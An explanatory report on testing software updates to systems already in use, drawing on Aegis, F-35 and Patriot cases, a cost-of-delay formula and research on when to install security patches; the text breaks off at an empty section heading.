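# Testing Software Updates on Systems in Active Use

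## What does it mean to test an update on a system in active use?

People often depend on a system while its software is being updated, as a crew depends on its ship's radar, a driver on a car's brakes, or a bank on its security software. Testing an update under these conditions means finding out, while the old version is still in use, whether the new one works and whether it has broken anything that worked before, which engineers call a regression. A fault in an update can take away a capability that people had the day before, whereas a fault in a product that nobody uses yet delays testing.

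Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the armed forces. They have long tested equipment before issuing it to troops, and they now update the software on ships and aircraft during operations.

### Developmental, operational and integrated testing

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, for example, connects a destroyer's radar, displays and weapons so that the crew can detect, track and shoot at aircraft, missiles, ships and submarines. Suppose engineers rewrite the part of the radar's software that distinguishes small drones from echoes off the sea.

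In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification and is safe to operate. For the radar, they would check that the new code detects a drone of a given size at the specified range, runs for the required number of hours without crashing, and still tracks missiles. In military aviation, developmental testing centres on safety of flight, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force.

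Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their real task with the system under realistic conditions. On the destroyer, it would check whether an ordinary watch team, perhaps tired, notices the drone in time and defends the ship while other ships are on the network and an opponent is jamming the radar. US law describes operational testing as a field test of whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says that developmental testing corresponds to what systems engineers call verification (the system meets its requirements) and operational testing to validation (the system performs as intended).

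The people involved differ as well as the questions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs this work, allows a contractor's staff to take part in operational tests only to the extent that they would support the system on real missions. Otherwise, engineers who know the code well could get the system through a test that it would fail with sailors operating it.

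A system can pass developmental tests without being shown to work under realistic conditions. In fiscal year 2015 the Navy sent a carrier group to sea with a new fire-control capability against air threats. Developmental tests in the two previous years had demonstrated a basic capability, but its effectiveness under realistic conditions was still "undetermined", according to *Aegis Modernization*, by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Later tests of another Aegis version, Capability Package 22-1, revealed shortcomings in operator training and documentation, which checking code against a specification is unlikely to find.

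Integrated testing means planning test events so that their data serve both developmental and operational evaluation. Sharing an event saves money and range time, but problems during it can leave both groups of testers short of data. In March 2024, the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy's operational testers used one flight test, with a ballistic missile target and a simulated interceptor, to learn about the new Aegis software on the destroyer USS Jack H. Lucas. Problems with the ship's radar and weapon system deprived them of much of the data they wanted, and DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal year 2024 records that the remaining data were insufficient to assess operational effectiveness.

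### The traditional sequence

For most of the past seventy years, the US Air Force kept developmental and operational testing separate, according to the National Academies. A new aircraft system went through developmental testing first. If it failed, the engineers went back to the design. If it passed, operational testers took over, and a failure at that stage sent the system back to developmental testing. Only a system that passed both could be fielded. Fielding means giving a system or a new version to the people who use it for real work.

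Follow-on operational testing examines a fielded system when its owners have modified it, its performance has slipped, or it faces a new mission or threat. It also checks whether repairs have fixed faults found in earlier tests. An update to a fielded system would therefore go through a smaller version of the same cycle: developmental test, operational test, fielding, and follow-on test.

The loop suited software that changed slowly. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for every stage. The Navy upgraded Aegis about every four years.

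Those intervals are now much shorter. Programmes using the Pentagon's software acquisition route must provide new capabilities at least once a year, and the department encourages them to go faster. JITC (2021), the Pentagon's Joint Interoperability Test Command, told its testers to expect releases as often as weekly from teams using one modern development method, and daily or even hourly from teams using a newer one, in which a release may contain a single change. When Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at shipping in the Red Sea in late 2023, a joint team from the Navy, the Missile Defense Agency and industry took between two weeks and three months to send Aegis fixes to the fleet, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024). The Navy can now send some updates to radar, sonar and weapons over the air while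 a ship is at sea. *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, a Breaking Defense article by two senior Navy Department officials, contrasts this with the older practice, in which an update waited for a maintenance period and a formal test event.

A full operational test campaign cannot keep up with releases that frequent. Aegis again gives the clearest public record. In the 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Navy planned four successive versions within one upgrade and expected to finish testing them in fiscal year 2024. In the 2024 edition, it planned five and expected to finish testing all but the newest in fiscal 2025. By the 2025 edition, there were six versions and the date was fiscal 2027. The Navy was adding versions while the tests were running, but this was not the only cause of delay. It also lost time when a test ship was unavailable, and mechanical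 trouble aboard the cruiser USS Chosin cut short a test period in March 2025. Whatever the cause, sailors can be left using software that has not been fully tested. The Navy had meant from the start to field Capability Package 22-1 before its operational testing was complete, and in 2025 DOT&E still judged that version unsuitable for operations, citing low reliability and concerns about availability.

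Waiting also carries risk when an opponent is adapting. A fix for this month's drone becomes less useful each week it spends in a queue, and meanwhile the crew fights with software that has a known weakness. According to the National Academies, a deployed AI model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so its owners must keep monitoring, retraining and retesting it for as long as it is in service. They also say that a process that cleanly separates developmental from operational testing fails for software and AI.

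### Delivery, deployment and the word "concurrent"

When a team releases software often, not every version reaches users. Delivering a version means handing it over, ready to run, in a test environment that nobody's work depends on. Deploying it means installing it on the systems people use, which for military software amounts to fielding, so a team can deliver every day and deploy twice a year. A version moves from delivery to deployment through the software pipeline, the chain of building, automated testing, staging and release, with control gates where someone decides whether it moves on.

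The distinction between delivery and deployment matters in practice. The Department of Defense instructs its operational testers to observe the testing of every software increment, even those "not intended for deployment", because data from a version that is never deployed can still reduce what they need to learn about a later one. The distinction also helps readers interpret claims about speed, since "daily releases" may refer only to delivery, and users face no new risk until deployment. Official language is not strict about these terms. The same instruction refers to capabilities "delivered to operations", which this report would call deployment.

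"Concurrent" testing is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that developmental and operational tests overlap in time, as in the March 2024 flight test, which served as both. It can also mean that testing overlaps with real use, as when a crew tries new software on a ship that may have to defend itself that night. Either can happen without the other. An integrated test on a range may not involve a ship on patrol, and a follow-on test aboard a fielded ship may have no developmental test alongside it. In procurement, concurrency has an older meaning, which is building a weapon in quantity before its testing ends. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), explains that US rules restrain this practice for major programmes by requiring DOT&E's opinion before production goes beyond a low initial rate.

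Overlap between the two kinds of test is mostly a planning problem. Testing a system while people use it raises a harder issue, because failures may harm people who never volunteered for the trial.

### Three ways to arrange testing and fielding

An organisation can finish testing a new version before anyone relies on it, release it to some users and test it while they use it, or release it to everyone and learn from what happens. US military rules allow something close to each of these approaches, and real programmes combine them.

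#### Test fully, then field

The Department of Defense requires dedicated field tests before a major system goes into full production. Trained operators run these tests under realistic combat conditions, using equipment representative of what the troops will receive. The test crews face the direct risk, in a setting that planners control. Testing also poses a less visible risk to everyone else, because they keep using the old version, with its known faults, until the tests end.

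The evidence is the most orderly of the three. Testers choose the conditions, decide in advance what to measure, and report independently of the people who built the system. But there is seldom much of it. In July 2022, the live firings with Capability Package 22-1 consisted of three missile events against stand-ins for anti-ship missiles. Trials on that scale can expose a serious flaw, but they cannot cover every sea, season and opponent. In its recommendations for fiscal year 2014, DOT&E nonetheless asked the Navy to align the testing of new Aegis versions with ship schedules, so that testing and reporting would be complete before the ships deployed.

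#### Field to a part, and test there

For its business software, the Pentagon provides for a limited deployment, supported by a preliminary operational assessment, then a fuller test before the system goes to everyone. Commercial engineers use similar but finer-grained methods, such as staged rollout, in which a growing share of users gets the new version, and shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.

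When an update is tested on a system in active use, the first users to receive it bear the risk. The evidence comes from their ordinary work, and users who still have the old version offer a comparison, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reported that the Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tried changes to the Aegis software before the Navy pushed them to ships in the Middle East, and that deployed ships received fixes ahead of the rest of the fleet. This order helped the ships in most danger soonest, but it made the changes harder to evaluate, because nobody can fairly compare a destroyer under attack in the Red Sea with one in calm waters. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the Navy's analysis, said that the changes had shown "a significant increase in capability", but he declined for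 security reasons to describe them, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of operational testing, propose in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that front-line units become "living testbeds" for incremental updates, provided the process stays controlled and reversible. A crew that can return to the previous version risks much less. Schmidt and Guertin also object to a recent restructuring that, by their account, cut their old office's resources by 80 percent. Although they are defending an office they used to run, they are right that testing in live units also takes skilled testers.

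#### Field to all, and evaluate from use

For urgent needs, the Pentagon allows programmes to field a capability in under two years and requires a plan for assessing it after deployment. Some testing still happens before deployment, but much of the evaluation takes place while the system is in use, which shifts the risk to everyone who depends on it.

This arrangement produces the most evidence and the most realistic evidence. The Defense Science Board found that significant insight into a system's performance comes after formal testing ends, and it urged the Pentagon to treat that knowledge as part of testing. Ships in the Red Sea campaign collected such knowledge by sending analysts on shore an account of each engagement, along with recordings from their radars, sensors and combat systems. The analysts used this material to advise crews on tactics and radar settings and to look for faults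 that new software could fix.

This kind of evidence has gaps that planned tests do not. It covers only the situations that happened to arise. If every ship has the new version, there are no ships running the old one for comparison. And because the crews received new tactics as well as new software, it is unclear which of the two deserves credit for a later shootdown.

### The question of testing in wartime

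War makes it more important to update systems quickly, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. Shanahan made both points in April 2025 at the public launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on testing military AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that military AI needs regular updates, above all during a conflict, because without them it will "go stale" and an adversary will learn to corrupt it. He said these updates might come in hours and days. He also warned that if forces rushed to field systems ahead of China, they would discover on the battlefield that the systems do not work as intended.

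Shanahan's later paper, *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), sets a rule of "no first use in combat", meaning that forces should validate advanced AI systems in training, experiments, exercises and wargames before using them in war. It also lists "field to learn" among its priorities. The two principles fit together well enough for a new system, which a force can test at home, field, and then learn from. They are harder to reconcile for an update to a system already in combat, because deploying each new version is, in a sense, a first use.

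At the April event, Shanahan asked how such testing would work in the midst of a shooting war, when the stakes and the pressure are high, according to a paraphrase in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He raised the possibility of having qualified testers inside combat units and added, "We've got to think our way through it."

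## When is it safer to update now than to wait?

A force deciding whether to update software during a war has to weigh the risk that the new version contains a fault against the risk that the old version fails before the new one arrives. Both happened to the Patriot missile batteries that the US Army sent to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The designers of the Patriot, a mobile air-defence system, expected it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the US Army first used it against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, and generally kept the batteries in fixed positions. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American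 soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed the failure to a software fault. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The Patriot's computer followed a missile by predicting where it would appear next and processing radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short by about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud at 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second) travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second,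 and GAO does not explain the difference. The battery would have missed the Scud on either figure, since GAO calculated that it would lose a target once the gate had shifted by about 137 metres, after roughly 20 hours of running.

The Army knew about the fault two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office released a corrected version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran ten days after its release because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

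The crews could have protected themselves without new software. Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing it every few hours would have kept the gate close to its target. Installing a new version, by contrast, took a battery out of action for at least one to two hours, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

One of those modifications may have helped to cause the failure. Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that a slightly slow clock should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same slow clock, nearly all of the error cancels. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by less than two millimetres. Skeel's explanation is that an earlier update had added a more accurate way to convert the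 clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full 0.34-second error remained.

Skeel does not say who told him this, and GAO does not mention it. But his account, unlike GAO's, explains why the error failed to cancel. If he is right, the Army needed the February update partly because an earlier one was incomplete, and a test that ran the system for several days would probably have exposed the problem. The Army ran such an endurance test after the war. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the corrected software might not have saved the soldiers even if it had arrived in time.

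### The cost of a day's delay

The choice between testing for longer and releasing sooner can be written as a formula. Suppose that each day of delay costs c, in whatever unit of harm the decision-maker prefers. Suppose also that the new version has a probability p of containing a serious fault, and that such a fault would do harm L if it reached users. Testing gradually finds faults, so that after t days the chance of a surviving one has fallen to p·exp(−t/τ). The constant τ (tau) describes how slow the testing is: after τ days, about 37 percent of the original risk is left. The expected cost of testing for t days is then

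c·t + p·L·exp(−t/τ)

The first term is the cost of waiting, which rises every day. The second is the expected harm from a fault that testing has missed, which falls every day but by less each time. The total is lowest when another day of testing would remove exactly as much expected harm as the delay would add:

best test time = τ·ln(pL/(τc))

When the logarithm is negative, the best test time is zero, because even the first day of testing would do more harm than good. The table uses illustrative numbers, with p = 0.2 and L = 100 in every row.

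| Cost of delay per day (c) | Slowness of testing (τ, in days) | Best test time | Chance that a fault survives | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.9 days | 5% | 11.9 |
| 4 | 5 | none | 20% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.6 days | 2% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 days | 10% | 16.9 |
| 1 | 20 | none | 20% | 20.0 |

The first two rows describe the same software with the same likely faults. A week of testing is worthwhile when delay does little harm, but no testing is worthwhile when delay does four times as much harm. The right amount of testing for a ship in port may therefore be wrong for a ship under attack.

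When τ is large enough, an organisation has good reason to skip testing rather than test for longer, because each day of slow testing finds too few faults to justify the wait. Speeding up the tests helps a lot. Cutting τ from five days to two shortens the wait and reduces the chance of a surviving fault from 5 percent to 2 percent.

The formula also counts a day of delivery as just as harmful as a day of testing, but delivery removes no faults unless somebody keeps testing in the meantime. The Patriot office took five days to write and release its correction, and delivery took another ten. The Army could have kept testing the new version during those ten days, and told crews not to install it if a fault turned up, without delaying its arrival.

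### How long to wait before installing a security patch

An administrator who installs a security patch as soon as it is released risks breaking the system, but one who waits risks a break-in through the hole the patch would have closed. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) tried to measure both risks in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. Their model doesn't include the administrator's own testing. The chance that a patch is bad falls as more of the other organisations install it without complaint, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers share tools.

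The study examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Vendors never issued a patch for 24 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or about 18 percent, close to the illustrative 0.2 above. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. The rate of discovery fell after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the study recommended patching at one of those two points. Adam Shostack, one of its authors, later summarised the finding by saying that about one patch in six was replaced, mostly within 30 days or so.

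These data also suggest that faults do not disappear exponentially. If they did, an average of 64 days would imply a median of about 44. The actual median was much lower, so testers and early users found many of the faults quickly and the rest very slowly. An organisation that fitted an exponential curve to its first week of results would underestimate how many faults remained after a month.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. Twenty bad patches are a small sample, and the changes of pace at 10 and 30 days might be due to chance. Revised patches were also not always harmful. The study counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it caused no trouble until a larger update conflicted with it in the fifth month. The study could not estimate the chance of a break-in, because it varied too much between organisations, so the recommendation to wait 10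 or 30 days is based only on the risk of a bad patch.

Beattie and colleagues' decision rule is also slightly off. They advise patching as soon as the expected cost of a bad patch falls to the expected cost of a break-in. But the total cost is lowest when the first is falling as fast as the second is rising, which is usually on a different day. With the illustrative numbers in the first row of the table, their rule gives a wait of 6.0 days, but the best wait is 6.9 days. In the second row, it gives a wait of nearly three days, but it is best to patch immediately.

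### What has changed since 2002

Waiting ten days to install a patch used to do most organisations little harm. Beattie and colleagues cited research on incident reports which found that attacks on a flaw peaked long after the patch came out. But the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attackers, on average, were using a flaw before its patch existed.

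Other measures are less alarming. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws added to the company's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23 percent of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. Another 15 percent followed within about a month, and for more than 60 percent the first evidence of exploitation came later than that. The median gap between publication and first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of only five days, but it measures the time from publication to a flaw's appearance on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities. Both companies sell security services,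 and their figures are not interchangeable because they measure different things. Both report that the typical gap has become shorter.

All of these averages leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. In 2025, Rapid7 counted confirmed exploitation in 0.8 percent of newly disclosed serious flaws. In the formula, c is close to zero for most security patches and very high for a few, so a single waiting period will be wrong for nearly all of them.

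In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws by four criteria, which The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists: whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used it, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). If patches still fail as they did in 1999–2001, an agency that meets this deadline will install most of the bad ones before anyone has announced a problem. That risk is reasonable to take for a flaw already under attack, but not for one that nobody is using.

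CISA cited attackers' use of AI as a reason for the directive, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, in which AI searches software for flaws. According to VulnCheck, 126 of them have become published vulnerabilities, and attackers are confirmed to have used only one. For now, AI may be increasing the number of patches administrators must test more than the number of attacks.

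### The argument that fielding has outrun testing

The Pentagon has the opposite worry, that new software reaches troops before anyone knows whether it works. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, written with John Robert of Carnegie Mellon University, former test directors Schmidt and Guertin (2026) develop a case they first made in 2025. They argue that realistic testing is falling further behind the pace of releases. Testers need to check every change for regressions, and that check keeps growing because a drone may depend on a satellite, a command centre and other drones, all of which also receive updates. Faults tend to appear where two systems meet, and testing either system alone will miss them.

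Their best evidence concerns the cost of late testing. The F-35 programme needed a simulator to test the fighter in combat scenarios too dangerous or expensive to fly. The first attempt to build one failed, and the programme had to start again. By the time the simulator was working, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and the faults that testers then found were more expensive to correct. Project Overmatch delivered a new capability quickly through over-the-air updates, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale was slow and complicated. They also claim that troops have discovered faults "too late", citing a news report on a drone trial in Alaska. This evidence is weaker, because a trial is where such faults ought to appear.

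Schmidt and Guertin also argue that skipping tests may not save time. Their 2025 article describes a paradox of trust in which commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they do not know, so software that arrives early may sit unused. If so, the benefit of a fast release is smaller than it looks, and c is lower than advocates of fast releases suppose. Schmidt and Guertin worry more that commanders may trust an untested system and build their tactics around it, which the 2026 paper describes as more dangerous than having no capability at all.

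That comparison suits a new weapon better than a repair. When a system is already in use, the alternative to the new version is the old one, and at Dhahran the old one had stopped working. The paper's rule that nobody should deploy an algorithm until testers have stressed it "in every way feasible" has a similar problem, because it sets no point at which testing can stop. The paper's practical proposals are easier to reconcile with urgent updates. It recommends automatic tests after every code change, which would reduce τ, and repeats an earlier call for releases that units can reverse, which would reduce L.

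### Estimates made under pressure

The formula gives a precise answer, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Army officials in 1991 thought delay would do little harm because they assumed, without anyone checking, that American crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They had the data to work out the limit, since a 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift, and a lost target, after about 20 hours, but GAO found that they never did this calculation. The harm from delay also grew with running time, from small for a recently restarted battery to enormous for one that had run for four days.

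Better data might have corrected the guess. Portable recorders were available that would have shown how the Patriots were performing, but the American commanders did not use them because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown. The warning came from Israeli units that did use them. By avoiding the immediate risk of a shutdown, the American commanders accepted a larger risk that they could not picture.

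Some errors in the estimates matter little. Because the formula depends on a logarithm, doubling p or L adds only three and a half days to the best test time when τ is five days. Larger errors can raise the expected cost substantially, whether they overestimate or underestimate the cost of delay. If delay costs 1 a day but an anxious commander estimates 4, the commander will install the update untested, at an expected cost of 20 instead of 11.9. A cautious office that estimates 1 when delay costs 4 will test for a week, raising the expected cost from 20 to about 33.

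The harm L is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on how many systems receive the fault at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, and the same fault on a few hundred would have done much less harm. The urgency that makes delay dangerous can also raise the probability p, because programmers in a hurry make more mistakes, as the incomplete Patriot update suggests.

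A temporary remedy makes these guesses less important. If the warning of 21 February had told crews to reboot every few hours, waiting for the correction would have meant losing cover for only a minute or so at each reboot. The Army could then have tested the correction for longer with little extra danger.

### Who gains from speed and who bears the fault

The formula assumes that the decision-maker bears all the consequences, which is rarely true. Schmidt and Guertin write that programme offices and contractors sometimes reduce their own risk of delay or overspending by accepting a higher risk that the system will fail in operation. An office must explain a missed deadline to its superiors, but it is the troops who suffer if the software fails. If an office bears only a quarter of the harm from a fault, then with the numbers in the first row of the table, its best test time falls from a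 week to zero, even though everyone has estimated the risks correctly.

The bias can also favour delay. Shostack observed in slides from 2005 that companies judge their IT staff by uptime and their security staff by the number of break-ins. He said the two groups have "huge fights" because IT staff are blamed for bad patches and security staff for missing ones. With the same numbers, an IT department that bears only a quarter of the harm from delay would test for two weeks instead of one.

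Waiting can also shift risk onto other organisations. An administrator who waits ten days learns from those that installed the patch on the first day and suffered any faults in it. Beattie and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, but they did not expect that to happen.

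## How do armed forces run developmental and operational tests together on fielded systems?

An update can reach users sooner, with no less testing, if developmental and operational testers work on it at the same time. The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for doing this with software in *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), also known as DoD Manual 5000.96. The details may change, because the acting head of the department's test office, DOT&E, promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" the department's test manuals.

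### One update from plan to use

In the destroyer example, planning for the new drone-detection software begins with the programme manager, the official responsible for developing and supporting the system. The manager works with intelligence staff to identify which failures would most damage the ship's mission, and sets a "definition of done", the conditions the code must meet before it moves to the next stage. Operational testers also contribute at this point. If they will want to know how quickly a watch team noticed a drone, they should request that measurement now so that the engineers build in a way to record it.

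During coding, the engineers run most of the tests. They test small pieces of the code, scan it for security flaws, and repeat old tests to catch regressions. Operational testers support this work and comment on demonstrations of new features. The development team decides when the code is ready for a separate test environment.

Before a version moves to staging, an environment that should closely resemble the real ship, testers check whether the parts work together, whether the radar still exchanges data with other systems, and whether an attacker could break in. The contractor's testers do most of this if the contractor owns the pipeline, and an integrated test team does it if the government owns it. Operational testers lead one activity at this stage, an assessment of whether a user can complete a whole task. The product owner, the member of the development team who ranks its work by what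 users need, then decides whether the version can move to staging.

In staging, testers load the system at least as heavily as a real mission would, and sailors try it and give their opinions. Operational testers now lead more of the work, including a second operational assessment, simulated attacks, and tests with neighbouring systems, which they run with JITC. Testers also run the regression tests for the third time. If the version passes, it moves into the production environment, where operational testers run the operational test, which is a follow-on test for a fielded system like Aegis. The decision on whether crews may use the new version comes only after this test. Once the version is in service, sailors monitor it, and their trouble reports help testers catch similar faults earlier next time.

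The manual is inconsistent about who decides whether to deploy. One passage assigns the decision to the product owner and another to the programme manager, and every programme has to name its decision-makers in its own test strategy. Under either passage, the operational testers help write the criteria for the gates and supply evidence, but the decision belongs to someone who is also responsible for the schedule.

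### Why pipeline data may not be enough

The Department of Defense wants its testers to automate as much as they can and to use data from every stage. It still requires independent operational testing when data from the pipeline cannot show how trained users and maintainers would cope in "contested, congested, and constrained" conditions. Roughly, this means that an enemy is interfering, many other systems are competing for the same airwaves, and the crew lacks something it needs.

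More pipeline data will not always fill that gap, because automated tests repeat situations that somebody thought of in advance, usually the engineers who wrote the code. The radar software might correctly classify ten thousand recorded tracks, but those recordings don't show what happens when a sailor has turned down the alarm because seagulls kept setting it off. Independent testers are more likely to try something the engineers did not expect, and they have less reason to want the version to pass.

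The manual does not say how much data is sufficient, so this requirement depends heavily on the testers' judgement. It also depends on staffing, because operational testers must step in when the data fall short but need to join the development team's daily work only "as resources allow". If testers are scarce, a programme may lose the early involvement that was meant to save time but still need the late test that causes delay. DOT&E, for example, lacked the staff to observe a cyber assessment of the Pentagon's office software in August 2025.

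Engineers also perform rollbacks during developmental testing, and operational testers then have to validate them under realistic conditions. Returning to the old version in a laboratory may mean little more than reloading a file, but a destroyer's crew might have to do it at night, without the engineers, while other ships are already sending data in a format that only the new version can read. If a rollback leaves a ship without its radar for an hour or two, the crew may be safer living with the fault, so the manual tells testers to check the efficiency of a rollback as well as whether it works.

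### What combined tests save, and what they strain

The most obvious benefit of combining the tests is that less separate testing is needed. The US Army has been trying out an upgraded Chinook transport helicopter with an aviation unit at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. These flights are not official operational tests, but data collectors from the Army's test command and DOT&E have attended them. DOT&E will use their data in its report and has encouraged the Army to continue, because the data should reduce what a later formal trial has to cover. Involving users early also saves money on repairs. A sailor who finds an alarm confusing during a demonstration can have it changed in an afternoon, whereas the same complaint after deployment may require a new release for every ship.

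The difficulties arise because engineers want controlled conditions, so they can find out why something failed, while operational testers want realistic ones, with bad weather, jamming and human error. If the radar misses a drone when all of these are present, the operational testers have learned something important, but the engineers may be unable to tell whether the new code was at fault.

Engineers and operational testers also disagree about when to stop changing the software. Engineers want to fix a fault before the next run, but operational testers want to keep the same version because each change makes the earlier results harder to use. Suppose a watch team tries to defend the ship twelve times, and the engineers change the software after the fourth and eighth attempts. The team succeeds twice with the first version, three times with the second and four times with the third. The overall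 success rate is 75 percent, but it mixes results from three versions, and only the last would go to the fleet. The last version succeeded in all four of its runs, but a version that works only 70 percent of the time would do that about a quarter of the time. So although the engineers have good reason to think the software is improving, the operational testers have little basis for saying it is good enough.

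Testers can reduce this conflict by matching each event to the maturity of the software. The operational test team for the F-35 fighter, which includes American, British and Australian members, uses early versions in small, tightly controlled flights to see how a new feature performs. It may also take early versions to large exercises, where conditions are more realistic and the F-35 has to work with other aircraft. The team generally reserves its dedicated operational tests, which simulate whole missions against varied threats, for the final version that squadrons will receive.

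The more general remedy is to share the data but evaluate it separately. Pipelines, including those that contractors own, must send their test results to a common repository in near real time, and the programme manager must give operational testers access to the contractor's test plans, scripts and environments. Engineers can then use a test run to check whether the radar reported the drone at the specified range, while operational testers use the same run to check whether the crew acted on the report in time. Separate evaluation protects the operational testers' independence, but the test event must still be realistic, and someone must record the data each group needs.

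The American military combines developmental and operational testing on the Global Command and Control System – Joint, a system already in use that gives commanders a shared picture of where forces are. According to DOT&E, the programme now includes some operational questions in its developmental tests, fields a maintenance release, and then has JITC test it at particular headquarters, because the programme's test environment does not reproduce each command's setup. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, JITC evaluated two releases with real data and real operators at Army and Marine Corps commands in the Pacific. The cyber tests planned for that year slipped into 2026 because the command chosen for them was not available.

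### The F-35 and its two lines of software

The F-35 is in active use while production continues and its software changes. Under a modernisation plan called Block 4, the Pentagon intended to add capabilities through a steady series of releases. In 2018 it expected to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026. It now expects to finish a reduced set in 2031 at the earliest, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

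Most American F-35s have an older set of computers and displays called Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2). Newer aircraft have Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), which provides the processing power and memory that many Block 4 capabilities need. Engineers therefore have to maintain two lines of software. The test office DOT&E concluded in its fiscal year 2024 article, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, that the programme could not correct the TR-2 software while it was developing the TR-3 software.

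The last three versions for the older aircraft show how the schedule slipped. The table uses DOT&E figures through September 2025.

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | No |

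Operational pilots flew each of these versions within two to nine months of its first developmental flight, so the two kinds of testing overlapped. The overlap did not speed up the release of 30R08. In February 2024 the operational test team issued a "stop test" order, citing two critical deficiencies and generally unstable software. The team allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024, but dedicated operational tests did not begin until September 2025, two and a half years after squadrons were due to receive the software.

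Meanwhile, operational pilots spent much of their time helping the engineers. Most of the aircraft built for developmental testing now had the newer hardware, so the operational team flew interim versions of the older software and reported faults to the contractor. In fiscal 2025 the team filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Involving operational testers early is useful for finding problems that only users would notice, but it is an inefficient way to find regressions, which the early stages of a pipeline are meant to catch.

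#### Aircraft delivered before they could fight

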